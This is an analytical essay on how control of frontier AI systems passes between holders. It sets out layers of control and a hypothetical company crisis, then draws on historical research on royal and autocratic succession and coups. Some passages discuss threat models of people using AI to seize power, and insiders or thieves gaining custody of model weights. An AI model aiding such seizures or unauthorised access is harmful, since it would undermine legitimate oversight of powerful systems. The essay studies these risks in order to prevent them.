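# Transferring Control over Powerful AI Systems without Succession Crises

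## What changes hands when control of an AI system passes on

Succession is the passing of control from one holder to the next. Political scientists have studied it mostly in monarchies and dictatorships, and business scholars have studied it in firms. The same problem now arises for frontier AI systems, the most capable AI models of their day. A few executives, directors, trustees and officials control these systems, and each of them will eventually resign, die, lose their job or be overruled by someone more powerful. What happens to the system then depends on what their control consisted of, and in an AI company it consists of several things that different people hold.

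The core of a frontier system is a very large file of numbers called the weights. Training adjusts these numbers, using a huge body of text and other data, until the model can answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks on its own. Anyone with the weights and enough specialized computers can run many copies of the model at once. The rest of the system consists of data centers, the software that passes requests to the model and filters its answers, the passwords and cryptographic keys that limit access to all of this, and the people who know how the parts work together.

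Google's Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a pair of messages to Google's staff from Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis. In October, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told prospective investors that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including its safety research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Whoever controls such a system can decide what a great many people may use it for and direct much of the labor that builds the next one.

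### Four layers of control

Legal authority is the right to decide, and it attaches to offices and votes. Shareholders or trustees elect a board, the board appoints and dismisses a chief executive, and laws and regulators limit them all. Even legal authority can have several holders. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust elects most of the company's directors while the founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designated alternate makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, but a safety committee in the non-profit that controls the company can halt a release even when the model meets the company's thresholds. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes both OpenAI powers and reports finding no equally clear rule in Anthropic's prospectus about who decides on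 a release.

Custody is practical possession of the weights, computers, passwords and keys. The people who have it are often not the people with legal authority. A director with a valid vote may be unable to log in to anything, and an engineer with no vote may be able to copy the model. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a research report on how a small group could use AI to take over a state, recommends that developers build security strong enough to hold against their own senior executives, which would mean that seniority alone does not give anyone custody.

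Another layer is the instructions that a model follows. Developers write a model specification, which sets out how their models should behave and whom they should obey, and train the models to follow it. A person or body whose instructions a model should follow is one of its principals. Anthropic calls its specification for Claude a constitution. The company can add guidelines on subjects such as medical advice or cybersecurity, but it intends them never to conflict with the constitution as a whole. Engineers can give a running model new instructions in minutes, but the dispositions it acquired in training change only with more training. A new chief executive who rewrites the specification therefore still has a model trained on the old one until engineers retrain it.

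Staff also know how to train the model, how to repair it, and what it looks like when something has gone wrong. They take this knowledge with them when they leave, so rivals can gain a good deal without obtaining the weights. On August 5, 2026, Google announced a new head for its AI laboratory DeepMind and said that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving after 27 years to found a company. Three other well-known researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, joined the venture. Google had already lost a co-lead of Gemini, Noam Shazeer, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026).

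Staff knowledge may be getting harder to separate from custody, though. If models write much of the code and do part of the research, some of the know-how that used to leave with employees stays with whoever has the model. This is an inference from Anthropic's disclosures, and nobody seems to have measured it. Nolan noted that Anthropic warned investors it could lose visibility into its own operations as it relies more on Claude for engineering, which suggests there may eventually be parts of the system that no employee fully understands.

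A crisis becomes possible when these layers move at different times or to different people, and they can move fast. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. ABC News reported the shutdown by 10:29 that night in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The company disputed the grounds for the order but obeyed it. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The order left the board, the owners and the weights where they were,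 so it was not a succession, but within a single evening it changed who could use the models.

### What can go wrong

The interval runs from when one holder's authority ends or is doubted until the next holder's is accepted, so it can begin while the old holder is still in office. Most intervals are uneventful. A succession crisis is a period in which it is disputed or unclear who holds authority, so force, speed or possession may decide who does.

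Seizure means taking or keeping control outside the agreed rules. The person who does it may be an outsider, a rival, the chosen successor or an incumbent who refuses to leave. Seizure is usually visible, at least afterwards. Drift is a gradual change in the purpose for which control is used, and it is harder to see because no rule is visibly broken. For example, a safety-minded founder might hand over to a slightly more commercial successor, who then picks someone slightly more commercial still, and each handover could follow the rules.

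Entrenchment occurs when a holder or group makes its control impossible to remove or revise. Preventing it conflicts with preventing the other dangers, because a rule that makes the holder hard to remove hinders a usurper but also protects a holder who ought to go.

### Kinds of transfer

Some transfers are planned, some are emergencies, and others are contested because people disagree about whether they should happen at all.

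The change at DeepMind in August 2026 was planned, and nobody disputed who was in charge. Hassabis, its chief executive, became its chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had worked at DeepMind for 13 years, took over daily operations and now reports to Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. Hassabis told staff that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while", so by Pichai and Hassabis's account, some practical control had moved well before the title did. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news, but this is weak evidence about the handover because the next flagship model was months late and Dean was leaving the same day.

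Practical control can also change hands without a change in job titles. In the same month, *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman* (Parekh, 2026) cited a report by The Verge that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was running the company day to day while Sam Altman remained chief executive.

In an emergency such as a death or sudden illness, everyone may agree that somebody must take over, but nobody may be ready. In *Governance Insights 2026* (2026), which is addressed to corporate boards generally, the law firm Davies recommends that a company's succession plan provide for short-term appointments to fill unexpected vacancies. AI companies have the same need.

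OpenAI went through a contested transfer in November 2023. Its board dismissed Altman on November 17, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Brockman, who then chaired the board, was not part of the meeting and lost the chair, as Fan and Nguyen recount in a law journal. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but that authority had little practical force without the staff's support. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, though Stokel-Walker notes that people still argue over what happened. The four layers help explain how the reversal was possible, though they don't settle which side was right.

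All of these transfers stayed inside one institution. Others are between two institutions, as when one company buys another, a developer hands its system to a public body, or a government takes a company over. Nolan lists possible nationalization among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. Transfers between institutions can also be planned, hurried or contested, but they are harder in one respect, because the receiving institution may get the legal title and the weights without any of the people who know how to run the system.

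### An invented example: Friday night

In a hypothetical case, a company with one frontier model has a seven-member board that includes the chief executive. At nine on a Friday night, the chief executive has a stroke and loses consciousness. The doctors cannot predict whether or when the chief executive will recover. Most people expect the deputy, the chief operating officer, to take over one day, but the company has no written emergency plan.

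| Layer | Who holds it on Saturday morning | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The board; the chief executive also remains in office, since illness alone does not vacate the post | Who can approve a release or dismiss staff before the board meets |
| Custody | Security and infrastructure staff with administrator passwords, and the firm that runs the data center | Whose orders they should take, and who has the chief executive's phone and keys |
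| Instructions | The model follows the same principals and rules as on Friday | Whether a message from the chief executive's account is genuine |
| Staff knowledge | A few dozen researchers and engineers, most of them at home | Whether they would work for the deputy |

The deputy could call the other directors and ask for a temporary appointment in writing, or simply start giving orders. Suppose the security team gets a request to cancel the chief executive's passwords and issue new ones to the deputy's office. A careful deputy and a usurper would send the same email, so the security team couldn't use it to tell them apart. If the board meets on Sunday and appoints someone else as chief executive, the deputy will still have the passwords.

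A rival inside the company, such as the head of research, has no right to command anyone on Saturday but may have the researchers' loyalty, and could tell the directors that the team will leave if the deputy gets the job. After OpenAI's experience, directors would have to take that threat seriously. A competing company could spend the weekend making job offers. A thief could use the confusion to send a plausible request for access to the weights.

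The government could not run the model on Saturday because it has neither the weights nor the staff. It could order the company to restrict access, as the US government did in June 2026, and its officials might sincerely believe that a frozen system is safer than a disputed one. But an order on the same terms as the June one would also shut out any foreign engineers the company needed to keep the system secure. Officials could also affect the outcome without issuing an order. If they phone the deputy and treat the deputy as head of the company, they give the deputy a standing that the board has not granted.

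In another version of this scenario, the board had voted in the spring that the deputy would become acting chief executive for 30 days in such a case, with no power to release a model, change its principals or replace the security staff without the board's consent. The directors confirm this by telephone at nine on Saturday morning and the staff accept it, so the interval lasts 12 hours. Without the plan, the six remaining directors can split three against three, and the interval continues until one side gives way or somebody acts without them.

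### Limits of the comparison with states

Most of the systematic evidence about succession crises comes from kings, dictators and ruling parties. Few studies connect it with AI companies, so applying it to them requires inference, which is weak in at least two places.

Companies, unlike kings, have courts and owners above them. When Hassabis changed jobs, Pichai had the authority to decide who succeeded him. When a king dies, nobody has that authority. Companies can even take their own government to court. In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic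 asked the full court to rehear the case, as Nolan reported. Litigation is a real check, but after more than seven months this dispute had no final answer, and the Friday-night company needs one by Monday. Courts can move faster when the only question is who holds a corporate office. Owners may be a weaker check at AI companies than elsewhere, since some founders, including Anthropic's, have deliberately limited investors' influence, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

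The other weak point is that people can copy AI systems, so two claimants can have the same weights. An outgoing holder can hand over the system and keep a full copy, and the successor may have no way of telling. Copying also helps, because if there are backups in several places, no claimant can gain leverage by threatening to destroy the system. But running a frontier model for millions of users takes data centers, which nobody can duplicate quickly, so a dispute might depend more on who controls the data centers than on who has the weights.

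Dictators have always needed soldiers and clerks, who could refuse to obey, and much of what political scientists know about succession concerns whom these people choose to back. Forethought estimates that AI companies could run millions or billions of copies of a system by 2030, if each copy were as efficient as a human brain, and argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace the people on whom rulers depend. If that is right, the historical record may understate how much a claimant gains just by having custody of the system.

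## Why leaders need successors and fear them

Soldiers, ministers and clerks back a ruler partly for what they expect to get in return, and a dying ruler can't promise them much. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that people under one man's rule return to a condition of war as soon as he dies unless they have a right of succession, which he called an "artificial eternity of life". Kokkonen and Sundell's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* compares an autocracy to an arch with the ruler as its keystone. In a democracy the legislature, courts and agencies carry on while one office changes hands. An autocracy depends more on its ruler, so everyone near the top has to think early about who comes next.

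### The coordination problem

An earlier article, *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014), starts from a ruler who shares the state's income with an elite, the nobles, generals or ministers whose support he needs. While the payments continue, most of the elite would rather keep what they have than try to take power, because a bid may fail and whoever wins is likely to get rid of the competitors. But the ruler will die one day, which gives his supporters a coordination problem. They can then keep their positions only if they all support the same replacement, and without a known successor they can't agree on one in advance. Each of them expects a fight and prepares for it, which gives the others more reason to prepare.

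An expected succession fight harms the ruler while he is still alive. Rush, in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem*, wrote that the day of the succession crisis "casts a long shadow before". A minister who expects a fight in five years may do better to start it now, because whoever carries out a successful coup (a sudden, illegal takeover by people inside the state) becomes the obvious person for the others to support. Some elites may act defensively, removing an ailing ruler early so that he doesn't die in office and bring the regime down with him. *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies* (Sharman, 2023) takes this possibility from earlier models of coups.

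The same thing could presumably happen in the invented company from the Friday-night example, well before the chief executive's stroke. If the chief executive were visibly ill and nobody knew who would take over, the head of research and the deputy would each have a reason to start collecting promises from researchers. The pressure should be weaker than at a royal court, because the loser would lose a job rather than risk execution.

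### The crown-prince problem

Naming an heir gives the elite somebody to agree on, but it also creates a rival to the ruler. The heir takes power as soon as the ruler goes, so he has a motive to remove the ruler early, and people who want favors from the next ruler start supporting him, which gives him more means to do it. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem in 1952. Sharman explains that the problem gets worse with time because an heir who waits may die before the ruler or lose his place. A nervous ruler can rotate heirs so that none becomes strong, but then each new heir knows that he won't be heir for long.

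Most of today's authoritarian rulers do not groom a successor, according to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022). This protects them from an heir but leaves their supporters to coordinate on a successor themselves.

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that a ruler is safer with a much younger heir. Such an heir can expect a long reign even after a long wait, so "the son is wise to simply wait for his father to die". Tullock thought this explained the appeal of primogeniture, the rule that the eldest child, usually the eldest son, inherits. The rule automatically picks one heir, who is normally a generation younger than the ruler.

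### When waiting pays

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the argument works and where it fails. The ruler has 10 years left, and an heir who tries to seize the throne succeeds with probability 0.6. The heir values only years on the throne, so a failed seizure and losing the place as heir are both worth zero.

If a coup today has a 0.6 chance of success, a son with 40 years left can expect 0.6 × 40 = 24 years of rule by attempting one. If he waits 10 years, he has a 0.9 chance of still being heir and 30 years left to rule, so he can expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 years and is better off waiting. The ruler's brother, with 15 years left, has less reason to wait because he would then have only 5 years on the throne.

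| Heir | Years left | Chance of remaining heir | Expected rule if he seizes | Expected rule if he waits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son | 40 | 0.9 | 24 | 27 | Wait |
| Brother | 15 | 0.9 | 9 | 4.5 | Seize |
| Son with a less secure place | 40 | 0.7 | 24 | 21 | Seize |

In general, let *T* be the heir's remaining years, *L* the ruler's, *p* the chance that a seizure succeeds and *q* the chance of remaining heir. Waiting is better when *q*(*T* − *L*) > *pT*, or equivalently when *L*/*T* < 1 − *p*/*q*. With the numbers above, 1 − *p*/*q* is one third, so an heir waits only if the wait will use up less than a third of his remaining years. If *q* falls to 0.7, the limit is one seventh, and the heir would need more than 70 years left. If *q* is no higher than *p*, no heir waits, however young he is, so Tullock's answer depends on the heir's place being safer than a coup.

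Some rulers' brothers have tried to undermine or overthrow them. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (Brownlee, 2007) lists Petán Trujillo, who plotted against his brother Rafael in the Dominican Republic in the mid-1930s, and Rifaat al-Assad, who tried to overthrow his brother Hafez in Syria in 1983. It also lists Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea, who ousted his uncle in 1979. The uncle was 18 years older, so closeness in age explains that case less well. We can't tell from this list how often brothers turn on rulers, because it leaves out the brothers who stayed loyal.

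Some medieval states, including Poland under the Piast dynasty and Kievan Rus, passed the throne from brother to brother anyway. Kokkonen and Sundell think they did so because the system always supplied an adult who could lead an army. Choosing heirs who posed little threat to the ruler would sometimes have left a child in command during a war.

### Fear on both sides

The assumption that failure is worth zero is too optimistic. Zhou (2021), in *Last step to the throne*, counted 27 crown princes in Chinese history since 221 BC who lost the title to a suspicious or dissatisfied ruler. That ruler or the next one executed 21 of them.

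The effect of harsher penalties depends on *q*. Suppose a failed seizure and a lost title are each as bad as losing 20 years of rule. The brother then gets 9 − 0.4 × 20 = 1 from seizing and 4.5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5 from waiting, so he waits. Fear can keep even an old heir loyal if he thinks waiting is safer than a coup, but it pushes him to act if he thinks waiting is more dangerous.

Zhou modeled this mutual fear formally. In each period the heir chooses how hard to build up his power and whether to challenge the ruler, and the ruler, whose health is declining, decides whether to strip him of the title. There is no conflict at first because a new heir is too weak to threaten the ruler. Near the end, the ruler gains little by removing the heir, since that would leave the regime without a successor. The danger is greatest in the middle years, when the ruler is still healthy and the heir has become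 strong. A sensible heir then keeps a low profile for a while, but one who expects to lose the title may strike before he has a decent chance of winning. In the simple calculation, a son whose chance of remaining heir has dropped to 0.3 can expect 9 years from waiting, but 10 from a coup with a one-in-four chance of success.

Protecting the heir's position should therefore make the ruler safer too, and in Zhou's model it does when the protection is an accepted rule such as primogeniture. But in the model a fixed order of succession can also be dangerous, because it may give the ruler an heir who is already strong enough to threaten him, and conflict can then start at once. A ruler who is free to choose can wait and name someone who is still weak.

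Applying this to AI companies takes some care. A deputy may be about the same age as the chief executive and may expect only a few years in the job, which looks more like the brother's position than the son's. But a deputy who tires of waiting can leave to run another company, an option no prince had, and that should make it easier to be patient.

### The heir as a barrier

*The Prince—or Better No Prince?* (Konrad and Mui, 2017) models two effects of appointing an heir. The appointment makes the heir a more serious threat to the ruler (the elevated threat effect), but it can also protect the ruler against other challengers (the barrier effect). A general who wants the throne has to defeat the ruler and then an heir who would otherwise lose the throne. If the general had a 0.6 chance of winning each contest and the two were independent, his chance of ending up in power would fall from 0.6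 to 0.36.

In *Winning the Game of Thrones*, Meng (2021) argues that a succession rule must let the old leader leave and the new one enter peacefully, and that the new leader's entry won't be peaceful if the successor has no power base. Meng favors making the vice president the successor in modern dictatorships, because a vice president already has resources that discourage other factions from contesting the handover.

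But the same resources would also help the vice president overthrow the president. The waiting calculation roughly shows how much strength a ruler can safely allow. With a 0.9 chance of remaining heir, the son waits as long as a seizure has less than a 0.675 chance of success. The brother's limit is 0.3. A ruler can therefore let a young heir become quite powerful, but an older heir weak enough to be safe may be too weak to stop anyone else from taking power.

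North Korea's rulers found a partial way around this problem. Goldring and Ward (2025), in *Authoritarian Survival and Leadership Succession in North Korea and Beyond*, argue that personalist rulers help their heirs build a following outside the ruler's inner circle. Once in office, the new leader governs through these followers, pushes his predecessor's circle aside and later turns on some of the followers too. This is a problem for the coordination argument, because it assumes the old elite stay loyal in the expectation that the heir will keep rewarding them, and in North Korea that expectation would have been wrong.

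### The case for keeping people guessing

When a ruler names an heir, other ambitious people lose their hope of inheriting and may see a coup as their only route to the top. Sharman considers this the neglected half of the problem, and cites Zimbabwe, where Robert Mugabe's firm backing of his wife as successor set off the coup that removed him.

Mexico had the best-known system of deliberate uncertainty. Under one party's long rule, the outgoing president picked the next one from his cabinet, a practice Mexicans called the *dedazo*, or finger tap. The American Prospect describes how the party then unveiled the chosen man at its conference and rigged the election for him. Sharman counts 11 peaceful handovers, one every six years, between 1934 and 2000. Each president made it appear that three or four secretaries were in the running and told the party his choice as late as he could. The party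 united behind the chosen man before the losers had time to organize.

Naming the successor late did not keep every losing contender loyal. Langston's *Breaking out is Hard to Do* studies presidential contenders who broke with the party in 1940, 1952 and 1988. Historians have also come to doubt that presidents simply chose whomever they liked. *Americas Quarterly* describes each choice as a careful balancing act among institutions.

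It is also hard to tell how much of the success came from secrecy and how much from fixed terms. Mexican presidents left on a known date, so the chosen man had only a short wait. If the ruler in the earlier example were due to leave in one year, even the brother would expect 0.9 × 14 = 12.6 years from waiting, against 9 from seizing, so he would wait. A fixed term can make waiting worthwhile for an older heir, as youth does for a son. A president who knows when he is leaving can also put off naming a successor until just before, while a ruler who might die at any time would risk dying without having named one.

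Succession was far more uncertain in the Ottoman Empire, and the results were much worse. Sharman recounts that for two centuries the empire had no formal rule for choosing the next sultan. The sultan sent his sons to govern provinces, and when he died they raced to the capital. The one who won over the court and the army became sultan, and the others died. Every prince had to prepare for that race from the day he got his province.

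### Why people back the side they expect to win

Whether an heir or a general can seize power depends on what everybody else does in the first hours. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, studied this in *Seizing Power* (2014), using data on coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and long interviews about seven attempts in Ghana. Singh concluded that coups are coordination games. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that in such a game each person wants to do what the others are doing, so each acts on a guess about the others. The side with the bigger army or more popular support may therefore lose.

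Suppose an officer values being on the winning side at 1 and supporting the side he prefers, the ruler's, at an extra 0.2. If he thinks the challenger will win with probability *x*, backing the challenger is worth *x* and backing the ruler is worth (1 − *x*) + 0.2, so he changes sides once *x* passes 0.6. If all the officers reason like this, the ruler survives only as long as they expect him to. His survival and his fall are both stable outcomes, and the officers' own preferences have little effect on which one occurs.

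Officers told Singh much the same. In the interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Democracy Paradox, 2022), he recalled that some had backed the side that seemed to be winning, even though they preferred the other, because they feared a civil war. This is also why plotters head for the radio station. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) retells Singh's account of the 1991 coup in Moscow. The plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side persuaded people that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters lost confidence in their troops and called off the attack on parliament.

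The theory doesn't explain every coup attempt. Turkish plotters captured a television station in 2016 and still lost, after President Erdogan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz noted that Singh's own account of Ghana in 1967 ends with loyal mid-ranking officers arresting the plotters, which looks more like loyalty than guessing the winner. Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from one country, and thinks Singh gives ideology too little weight. In Tokyo in February 1936, rebel officers had sympathizers among the generals and might have gained more, but the emperor ordered the army to put them down, and after that nobody who mattered could support them.

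The Tokyo case counts against Singh on ideology, but it also helps explain why a clear succession rule works. Everyone knew whose word was final and knew that the others knew it. A good rule creates the same shared knowledge before a crisis starts. When the ruler dies, officers salute the heir because each expects the others to. The rule can work without being wise or fair, but it gives no protection if the elite privately expect one another to ignore it.

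Expectations can also let a minority win. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, of Forethought, uses Singh's work to explain how a tenth of an army might take over while most of the rest opposed it, because the opponents couldn't safely find out how many others agreed with them. He expects advanced AI to make coups easier.

The security team in the Friday-night company would face a mild version of the officers' choice on Saturday morning. If they expected the deputy to be in charge by Monday, refusing the deputy's email would seem bad for their careers, and complying would help the deputy win. OpenAI's staff revolt in 2023 may have grown in a similar way, with each person who joined making it safer for the next. Both comparisons are inferences. Employees can call each other and consult lawyers, which officers in the middle of a coup mostly can't, and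 many at OpenAI may simply have wanted Altman back.

### What a rule has to do

A succession rule can settle expectations only if it points to one person and everyone can work out who that is. Kokkonen and Sundell accept that a king's eldest son is very unlikely to be the best person for the job, but they still count the lack of choice as an advantage because nobody can argue about who is eldest. Letting monarchs appoint their heirs worked less well because monarchs put off the decision or changed their minds. Doubt about who was the rightful heir led to the Norman invasion of England in 1066.

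The succession rule must also make waiting worthwhile for the heir. It can do this by choosing someone with many years ahead of them, fixing the date on which the present holder leaves, or making it hard to drop the heir on a whim. But a ruler who can't easily drop an heir is stuck with one who turns out to be dangerous or useless.

Finally, heirs have more reason to wait if those who lose peacefully keep something that a failed coup would forfeit. The insecure son in the table seized the throne because waiting was worth 21 years of rule and seizing 24. If an heir who lost his place peacefully kept lands or an office worth 12 years of rule, and a failed coup would forfeit them, waiting would be worth 21 + 0.3 × 12 = 24.6, and he would wait. But a winner may prefer to kill the loser. In Egorov and Sonin's model in *The Killing Game*, a loser who survives fights again, so killing him makes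 the winner safer for a while, but it also makes the winner more likely to be killed if he later loses to someone else. A company can be more generous to losers at less risk. A losing candidate usually keeps any shares and can work elsewhere, although at an AI company that may mean taking valuable knowledge to a competitor.

The present leader may be the wrong person to write the rule on how a new leader treats the old leader's supporters. *Succession Rules and Leadership Rents*, by Konrad and Skaperdas, compares systems that differ in this treatment. Where supporters had to fight harder over the succession to avoid a grim fate, the sitting leader kept more of the gains from power and paid them less.

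## What monarchies and dictatorships show about succession rules

If Tullock was right about young heirs, rulers who had them should have lost their thrones less often. Kokkonen and Sundell tested this using records of 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They grouped the monarchs by whether their state used primogeniture, passed the throne from brother to brother, or held elections in which a small elite picked the king, usually from one royal family.

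They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered the monarch or forced an abdication, or if the monarch died in a civil war. They left out foreign conquests because the theory is about a ruler's own elite.

| | Primogeniture | Election | Brother to brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
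| Average age on taking the throne | 26.0 | 30.4 | 35.3 |
| Average age gap to the successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |
| Followed by a son | 56% | 25% | 22% |

Some of this gap could reflect the period rather than the rule. Few states had primogeniture in 1000 and most had it by 1800. Over the same centuries, murders of monarchs fell from 1.1 per 100 years of rule in the eleventh century to 0.19 in the eighteenth. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore estimated a hazard, which is the risk at any given moment that a reigning monarch will lose the throne. Once they allowed for changes over time, the hazard was 75% lower under primogeniture than under election, and 98% higher under brother-to-brother succession than under election. When they also took account of parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, the hazard was 63% lower under primogeniture and 38% higher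 under brother-to-brother succession, though the second difference could have been chance.

The strictest models compared each state only with itself, so the results depend on the 12 states that changed their succession order. The hazard was still 66% lower under primogeniture than under election, and about 2.6 times as high under brother-to-brother succession. Both differences were larger with an older list of depositions that leaves out most murders and deaths in civil war.

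Elected kings were safer than kings under brother-to-brother succession, even though only the latter system gave the elite a known adult successor. Kokkonen and Sundell concluded that a ruler is better off with no clear successor than with one of about the same age. On this evidence, the crown-prince problem was a bigger threat to rulers than the coordination problem.

The evidence on why young heirs helped is weaker. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were four to six times as likely to have lost the throne by force as those succeeded by sons. But a usurper rarely hands the throne to his victim's son, so the difference may exist because depositions kept sons off the throne, not because having a son as heir protected a monarch. Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledged this possibility.

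Primogeniture also depended on a supply of heirs. Only 56% of monarchs under the rule had a son succeed them. Depositions can account for at most 16 of the other 44 percentage points, so at least 28% of these monarchs ruled until death or gave up the throne freely, yet had no son succeed them. The rule therefore also had to specify who was second and third in line.

In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, states with primogeniture, where birth order determined the heir, lost more monarchs to foreign enemies than other states did. They gained an advantage only after 200 to 300 years. Kokkonen and Sundell suspect that inexperienced heirs fought badly at first, while peace at home slowly made these states stronger. Of the 19 states that had primogeniture throughout the period, 10 survived to its end and foreign enemies conquered only one, Mallorca. All 11 states that never adopted it disappeared,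 nine of them by conquest.

### Laws that had already worked once

Kokkonen and Sundell counted a succession law only if at least one succession followed it and the new monarch reigned for at least a year. They then dated the law from the reign of the monarch who adopted it. If a new law failed the first time it was used, they kept the state in its old category and attributed the violence to the old system. Poland adopted primogeniture in 1791, but its neighbors conquered it before anyone inherited under the new law, so that attempt doesn't appear as a failure of primogeniture.

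This makes the laws look better than they were. At most 31 of the states ever had primogeniture. If the coding rule guaranteed two peaceful reigns in each of them, the adopter's and the first heir's, a rough calculation without those 62 reigns leaves about 72 depositions among 389 monarchs, which raises the rate from 16% to 19%. The rule may also have placed failed attempts at primogeniture in the elective column. But to make the two rates equal, about 89 of the roughly 189 depositions in that column would have to be such failures, which seems far too many. Kokkonen and Sundell also got similar results when they classified states by long-standing practice instead of by law.

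The coding rule matters more to someone choosing a new succession rule, because the data describe laws that people had already obeyed at least once. They don't show how likely a new law is to hold the first time.

Reverse causation is a more serious problem. A king strong enough to impose primogeniture on his nobles might have kept his throne until he died even without it. Comparing each state with itself over time removes permanent differences between states, which can change the result. Monarchs who ruled alongside a parliament had about half the hazard of others when compared across states, but this advantage disappeared within states. The advantage of primogeniture remained, but the comparison would not detect whether a king had grown stronger shortly before he changed the law.

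The pattern also appears in nine present-day monarchies, eight of them Arab. None of the 11 monarchs who came to power under primogeniture since 1900 lost the throne to relatives or other members of the elite, while 11 of the 33 in the other monarchies did. Only three of the nine countries had primogeniture, so almost anything else those three have in common could explain the difference.

### Deaths that nobody timed

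Kokkonen and Sundell (2020), in *Leader Succession and Civil War*, found that successions substantially raised the risk of civil war in European monarchies. They combined data on civil wars with the fates of monarchs in 28 states over 800 years. To separate the effect of succession from other causes of war, they looked at what followed monarchs' natural deaths, because rebels don't choose when those happen. Primogeniture reduced the danger, and succession wars became far less common as hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones.

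Because natural deaths came at random times, this is strong evidence that successions themselves caused wars. It is weaker evidence about primogeniture, which states did not adopt at random. It also qualifies the finding about elected kings, since a ruler without a clear heir may be fairly safe while he lives, but his death may lead to war.

### Rules that bind and rules on paper

Modern dictators mostly rule under constitutions, and many have accepted written rules about who replaces them. Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, found that dictators with institutionalized succession rules faced fewer coup attempts. They argue that such rules give some members of the elite more to gain by waiting than by plotting, which makes it harder for plotters to recruit. They tried to account for reverse causation with instrumental variables, a method that relies on finding something that influences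 whether a country has a succession rule but has no other connection with coups. The method is unreliable if there is another connection, and data can't fully rule that out.

A succession rule also offers nothing to people who want to abolish the regime. A minister may wait if he has a fair chance of becoming president later, but an officer who plans to dissolve the presidency doesn't care who is next in line. Sudduth makes this kind of objection about dictators' institutions in general in *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won't prevent your overthrow*. More than 62% of coups between 1946 and 2010 changed the regime.

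A ruling party can provide a way to choose the next leader without naming a successor in advance. Brownlee's study of hereditary succession covers 258 rulers of non-monarchical autocracies since the Second World War, including 22 cases in which a son might plausibly have inherited power. Five of the seven rulers who predated their parties groomed their sons, and all five sons took office. Only three of the 15 rulers whose parties predated them installed a son. The elite seem to have accepted a son mainly when they had no tested way of choosing somebody else. With only 22 cases, though, a few different outcomes would have changed this pattern.

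Meng, in *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020), asks why similar-looking institutions hold in one country and collapse in another. Between 1946 and 2008, autocratic leaders had a ruling party 87% of the time and a legislature 85% of the time, and 93% of autocracies had a constitution. Yet 44% of their leadership changes were not peaceful. Meng attributes the difference to institutionalization, meaning rules and offices that bind a leader because other people hold real power to enforce them. A leader who keeps a vice president or defense minister in office for years lets that person gain money, followers and a public profile, which gives the elite someone to rally around if the leader breaks the rules.

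After independence, Tanzania and Guinea each had a single ruling party, a legislature that met regularly and elections on schedule. Under Tanzania's founding president, Julius Nyerere, the constitution came to include term limits and name the vice president as successor. Nyerere kept the main cabinet posts filled and rarely changed his vice president. He retired in 1985, his chosen successor took over quickly, and the same party stayed in power through four peaceful changes of leader.

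Guinea's constitution had no term limits and no clear procedure for replacing the president, Ahmed Sékou Touré. He had no prime minister or defense minister for more than half his time in office, and the defense ministers he did appoint lasted less than three years on average. When he died during emergency heart treatment in 1984, the army seized power before the succession was settled. It disbanded the ruling party, dissolved the legislature and abolished the constitution.

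The contrast illustrates Meng's argument well but can't prove it, because Nyerere retired at a time he chose, while Touré died suddenly. Meng's case for making the vice president the successor comes from a later article on constitutional rules across African autocracies. Sharman counts that article among the studies linking named successors to more peaceful transfers.

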